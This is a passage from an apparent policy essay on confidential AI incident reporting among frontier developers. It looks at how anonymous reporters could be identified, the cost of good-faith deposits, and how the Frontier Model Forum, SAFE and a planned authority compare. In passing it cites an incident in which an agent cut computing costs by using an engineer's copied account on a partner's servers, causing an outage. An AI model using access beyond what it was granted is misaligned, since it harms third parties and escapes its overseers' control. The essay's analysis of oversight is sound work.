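Someone outside the Forum who knows only that one of its six members sent a report has a one-in-six chance of guessing which one. Another member can rule itself out, so its chance is one in five. If only two members run the kind of test described in the report, the outsider's chance rises to one in two, and the other member that runs such tests knows who sent it.

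Every useful detail makes guessing easier. Imagine a reader who knows that each detail in a report fits the real sender and thinks there is an even chance that it fits any other company. If all *n* possible companies were equally likely at the start, then after *k* details the reader should believe that the real sender wrote the report with probability

1 / (1 + (n − 1)/2ᵏ).

| Details in the report | Outsider, six companies | Fellow member, five companies | Outsider, 100 companies |
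|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 62% | 67% | 7% |
| 4 | 76% | 80% | 14% |

The long message about the booking service contains at least four such details: an agent that cuts computing costs, an engineer's copied account, a partner's servers and a four-hour outage. In a group of six, removing the sender's name from that message would do almost nothing to hide who sent it. The advice to check what copied accounts can reach contains only one of these details, so the body could pass on that sentence and withhold the rest. Peers would then know what to check but have little idea how serious the problem was or why the developer had missed it.

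A customer could also identify the sender of an anonymous report by elimination. If the customer asks all six developers whether the report was theirs, the five that didn't send it have every reason to say so, and their denials identify the sixth even if it refuses to comment. To prevent this, members would have to agree never to confirm or deny a report, and each innocent company would have to accept some suspicion to protect the others.

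A body could wait until it had several similar reports and combine them into one piece of advice, so that neither the timing nor the details pointed to one company. But this conflicts with the need for speed. If OpenAI had reported its May warning and the body had waited for a second company to report something similar, the advice might have arrived after the attack in July.

Having more members would make the reporting developer harder to identify for some incidents but not others. Many of the more than 120 organisations in SAFE's coalition could have an agent that misuses a staff account, but very few could have an incident while training a frontier model. A developer that reported a frontier training incident would be roughly as easy to identify in SAFE as in the Forum, and easier still in an authority with three members.

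It may be more realistic to let members know who sent each report and restrict what they do with it. The Forum's list of permitted uses already imposes some restrictions. Named reports would also let members see who never contributes, but a developer that sent one would depend much more on legal protection and its rivals' good behaviour than a pilot who reports an incident does.

### Making it worth taking part

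Wei and Heim offer a way to compare reporting systems before building a new one. They look at a system's goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They apply this to nine cases from safety-critical industries. They find that few systems manage both learning and accountability, which is a warning for the planned authority because it would try to do both from the start.

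They also list several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, judging whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. One report can't easily serve all of these. Peers need to know the cause but not the sender's name, while an insurer pricing a developer's policy needs the name and the size of the loss. A body that tried to satisfy everyone would have to collect more than most developers would want to send. The Forum or SAFE would find it easier to start with preventing repeat incidents and leave the other uses to somebody else.

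Kolt and colleagues' deposit, refundable for taking part in good faith, would at least give a voluntary body something to withhold, but it might have to be large. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million and the body had a 10% chance of discovering that the developer had hidden it, the deposit would have to exceed $100 million for hiding the incident to cost more on average than reporting it. If the body returned $20 million of a $100 million deposit each year, the $60 million left after two years would be enough only for incidents that cost less than $6 million to report.

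Someone would also have to define good faith. If a developer lost its deposit only for knowingly withholding an incident, it could protect the money by never searching its logs, but if it lost the deposit for missing any incident, it would be punished for honest mistakes. It might be better to let a developer keep its deposit if it carried out agreed searches and let an outsider check them. Anthropic did this to some extent when it went back through its transcripts and gave METR access.

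Helping outsiders report what they find also makes silence riskier. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a system for researchers who discover flaws in other organisations' AI. The same flaw often affects many systems, but a researcher who wants to warn a dozen developers may have to spend a day or more filling in forms. The designers surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they were often hard to locate, defined their scope unclearly and failed to collect the details needed to judge urgency. Outside researchers have no embarrassing internal records to hide, but they can test only what they can reach, so such a system would rarely uncover an incident inside a developer's training or test environment.

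The table compares the main arrangements on five points: whether the receiver neither punishes nor competes with the sender, whether the sender has legal protection, whether anyone can check for omissions, whether silence is penalised, and whether members must give information to get it. The assessments of SAFE and the planned authority may change once their organisers settle the details.

| Arrangement | Receiver | Protection | Verification | Sanction | Reciprocity |
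|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Fair: no power to punish, but members compete | Fair: limits on use, no special protection in court | None announced | None announced | Fair: all six signed, but no minimum contribution announced |
| SAFE, as drafted | Good, if its governance is independent | Weak: confidentiality only | Fair: companies keep records and SAFE reviews failures | Weak: learning comes before enforcement | Weak: others could use its published advice without reporting |
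| Standards Authority, as planned | Doubtful: competitors would found it and it might punish | Undecided | Potentially good: accredited auditors | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cross-testing, abandoned | Poor: a direct competitor | Unknown | Good for models, poor for past incidents | Fair: an ignored warning could count in court | Good: each side tests the other |
| Embedded evaluators | Fair: not competitors, but the developer chooses them | Fair: contracts and redaction | Good, if they can see logs and tickets | Fair: they can publish, within limits | None: rivals learn only what becomes public |
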